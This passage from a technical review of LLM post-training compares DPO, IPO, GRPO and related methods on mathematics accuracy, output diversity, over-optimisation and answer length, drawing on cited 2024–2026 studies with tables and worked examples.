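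Lanchantin and colleagues often saw online DPO training diverge suddenly. On mathematics, keeping the reference model frozen and training faster made responses more likely to become very short, and when they did, accuracy on the validation problems fell too. The likelihood term that helped plain DPO so much on word problems made no difference here, because the chosen responses lost little probability without it.

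### The advantage depends on the model and the test

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li (2026) compared methods on Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, using the same code and training prompts. The preference pairs came from the models' own responses to GSM8K problems, and SFT used the dataset's written solutions. The online method, SGRPO, is a version of GRPO. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. It leaves out the 3-billion-parameter models because the scoring program rejected most of their answers for incorrect formatting.

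| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5% | 58.0% | – |

At 0.5 billion parameters, the size the Countdown projects used, online training did slightly worse than DPO and IPO and cost 46 times as much. At 1.5 billion parameters, it beat DPO by 8.9 points. Xiaoyi Li attributes this to the larger model producing enough correct responses to learn from, which fits how RLOO and GRPO calculate their scores. The Countdown models had first learned from worked examples and solved about 30% of the prompts before RLOO began, so they had more correct responses to learn from than the 0.5B model here.

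The advantage did not carry over to harder problems. On the MATH dataset, five of the trained 1.5B models scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, with SGRPO at 26.6% and DPO at 26.5%. The GSM8K test accepts only answers in an exact format, so models trained with the online method may have partly learned how to present an answer.

The comparison doesn't settle whether DPO or IPO is better. IPO led by 3.2 points at 1.5B, averaged over three runs each, and DPO led by 2.5 points at 7B. Both methods used β = 0.1, which lets DPO move much further from the reference model than IPO, so these gaps may be due more to the choice of β than to the loss. In a separate test of 20 preference losses at 1.5B, with five runs each, none was significantly better than plain DPO after correction for the number of comparisons.

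Online sampling therefore seems to help when a model can already solve a fair share of its training problems. In these two papers, its advantage over offline DPO on mathematics never exceeded 9 points, well below the gap of 12 to 24 points between IPO and RLOO on Countdown. Neither paper tested online IPO.

### How much variety survives

Sampling a model again doesn't help if it gives the same answer every time. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this loss of variety in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning by the average distance between their text embeddings. They removed the written reasoning first, so the figures cover only final answers. The table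 shows each stage's effect as a share of the base model's variety.

| Model line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

DPO removed 4% of the base model's variety in one model line and 23% in the other, so the loss function alone doesn't determine how much variety DPO removes. The two lines used different preference data, and the Think model had little variety left to lose after SFT on text from only two teacher models.

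The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model and kept nearly all of its variety. But they answered 49–61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, so they may have stayed varied partly because training changed them so little. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model sharply. On GSM8K, the last stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's variety.

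Some of this loss of variety is harmless, because removing wrong answers also reduces variety. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement with correct responses only. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the decline remained, so the correct answers had also become more alike. On the programming test MBPP, only 38% remained.

In theory, the best policy for a perfect verifier's labels leaves the frequencies of correct answers relative to one another unchanged. For IPO, this also follows from the formula for the best policy in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026).

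In practice, training approaches that policy unevenly. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.5, another with probability 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.4. Its average reward is 0.6. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the average online update to that score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The common correct answer gains 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the rare one gains 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. After one step of size 1, the common answer is 5.9 times as likely as the rare one, up from 5 times. Early in offline training, the common answer is also updated more often, because it appears in more pairs. IPO would eventually even this out, because the rare answer's score keeps changing until it reaches its target too, but real runs tend to stop before then.

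There is little separate evidence for IPO. In Li's recommended IPO run on Countdown, the entropy of the model's token probabilities barely changed. Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy fall substantially in their online and semi-online runs on mathematics, with both DPO and GRPO. They saw no fall with offline DPO, but they measured entropy on the training responses, which in that run did not come from the current model.

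### When more training makes the model worse

DPO and IPO are both affected by over-optimisation, in which a model keeps getting better at its training objective while its real quality declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that with DPO, IPO and SLiC, the policy's win rate eventually falls as it moves further from the reference model. The trend appears in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

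*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, with both DPO and IPO, the entropy over the ten most likely tokens rose early in training and later fell. The win rate often began to fall at the same time as the entropy. Falling entropy may therefore be a warning sign, and a trainer could track it without a judge to help decide when to stop.

A stronger pull towards the reference model also helps. On a summarisation task, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that most of the earlier methods it tested over-optimised at β = 0.01, even those with extra safeguards. The paper's own version of DPO reweights the examples to correct for the gap between the policy and the source of the data (importance sampling). It stayed much closer to the reference model and did not over-optimise.

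But staying close isn't enough when the data cover some responses thinly. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C equal probabilities. In the data, A beats B 99 times, and C appears only once, when it beats A. If A's reward is really 1 higher than C's, the Bradley-Terry model gives C a 27% chance of that win. IPO at τ = 0.1 has a target margin of 5 for both A over B and C over A. The policy can meet both targets, so it makes C about 150 times as likely as A and gives C 99% of the probability. The other 99 comparisons don't prevent this, because none of them involves C. DPO has no finite optimum on these data and would push C's probability even higher.

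Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that cases like this exist for DPO at every β and for IPO at every τ. In their construction, the data cover the best answers well and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The trained policy still has at least a 10% chance of earning over 0.15 less than the best available one. They also prove the reverse case, in which a model that starts with the best policy gets worse in training because a rare good answer loses a comparison by chance.

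A verifier removes this kind of luck from correctness pairs, but a rare wrong answer that it mistakenly accepts can have the same effect. Mathematical ability can also suffer when the preferences are about something else. In Rashidinejad and Tian's experiments with chat data, DPO changed GSM8K accuracy by −4.6 to +5.5 points across four set-ups. SimPO lowered it in all four, by up to 13.7 points.

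### Factual answers that became shorter or less relevant

Preference labels can be accurate and still leave out part of what users want. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make fewer false claims in long answers. An automatic checker, VeriScore, split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence to support them. An answer's precision is the share of its claims that have support.

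For DPO, the team sampled ten responses per prompt and paired a more precise one with a less precise one. More precise responses tend to be shorter, since leaving out doubtful claims raises precision. Training on these pairs made the model's answers much shorter, because the pairs unintentionally rewarded brevity, as cost pairs do. The team therefore kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by no more than about 10%.

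For the online method, GRPO, they could put several aims into the reward:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × [1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0]

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, and the DPO row uses the length-matched pairs.

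| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

With matched lengths, DPO no longer made answers less detailed than the starting model's, but a judge usually preferred the starting model's. GRPO with the relevance term reached the same precision, and the judge slightly preferred its answers.

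Most of that advantage came from the reward rather than from online sampling. When GRPO rewarded only precision, its win rate was 43.5%, 5.7 points above DPO's. Adding the relevance term raised it another 10.9 points. In an early experiment without that term, the online-trained model went off topic. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. A trainer could also build relevance into DPO pairs by requiring the chosen response to win a judge's comparison. The paper doesn't test this, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is due to offline training.

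### Online methods that shorten answers

Online reinforcement learning often makes reasoning longer. When Microsoft trained its 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning model with GRPO, the average response grew from 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 steps, even though the reward included a length penalty. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) proposed Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) to control this growth. GFPO samples more responses to each prompt than GRPO does, keeps only the k shortest, and updates the model by comparing the rewards of those k responses.

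The discussion of token costs used four responses: A (correct, 120 tokens), B (correct, 600), C (wrong, 40) and D (wrong, 900). With k = 2, GFPO keeps the two shortest, C and A, then makes A more likely and C less likely. Several recipes for preference pairs leave this comparison out, but GFPO includes it whenever a short wrong answer turns up.

A second version ranks responses by reward per token. If a wrong answer has a reward of −1, the order is A, B, D, C, because a long wrong answer loses less per token than a short one. With k = 3, this version discards C and penalises D, so it discourages long wrong answers more and short ones less.

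A third version keeps the shortest responses, but more of them for hard prompts. The table shows averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 9,500 |
| GRPO | 72.1% | 13,000 |
| GFPO, 4 shortest of 24 | 72.3% | 11,000 |
| GFPO, 4 to 8 shortest of 16, by difficulty | 72.9% | 11,400 |
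| GFPO, 8 best of 16 by reward per token | 71.7% | 10,200 |

Shrivastava and colleagues report that ranking by reward per token removed 71–85% of the length that GRPO had added, depending on the benchmark. The model used 22% fewer tokens on average than with GRPO, but still wrote more than it did before reinforcement learning. Training on cost pairs has often cut length well below the starting point, so its percentage reductions aren't comparable with these.

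None of the accuracy differences from GRPO was statistically significant, but real losses can go undetected on small benchmarks. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, accuracy was 72.4% with GRPO and 69.5% with reward-per-token ranking. The method also needs more training compute. Keeping the six shortest of eight responses barely reduced length, so shortening answers substantially requires more samples. This extra sampling happens only once, during training, and every later answer then takes less compute.

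Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, obtained shorter answers without rewarding brevity at all. Their method is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) and is unrelated to DPO despite the similar name. It works like this:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt and check them.
2. Show the model a correct response from the same batch, together with the prompt.
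3. Have it recalculate the probability of each token in its original attempt, now that it has seen the solution.
4. Train the model, without the solution in view, towards these new probabilities.

If a token had a probability of 0.3 before the model saw the solution and 0.6 afterwards, SDPO gives it a score of log 2, or 0.69. A token that looks like a mistake in hindsight becomes less likely, so it gets a negative score. GRPO gives every token in a response the same score, so when a response is correct, it reinforces the useless detours along with the useful steps. SDPO can penalise the detours separately, which may be why its responses are shorter.

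The team trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B Instruct on four science subjects and a tool-use task. SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and its responses were up to 11 times shorter. After five hours of training, SDPO was ahead in seven of the ten combinations of model and task. About nine tenths of its average lead came from chemistry, where it beat GRPO by 23.3 points with Olmo and 6.4 with Qwen. On the other tasks, the two methods were about equally accurate on average.
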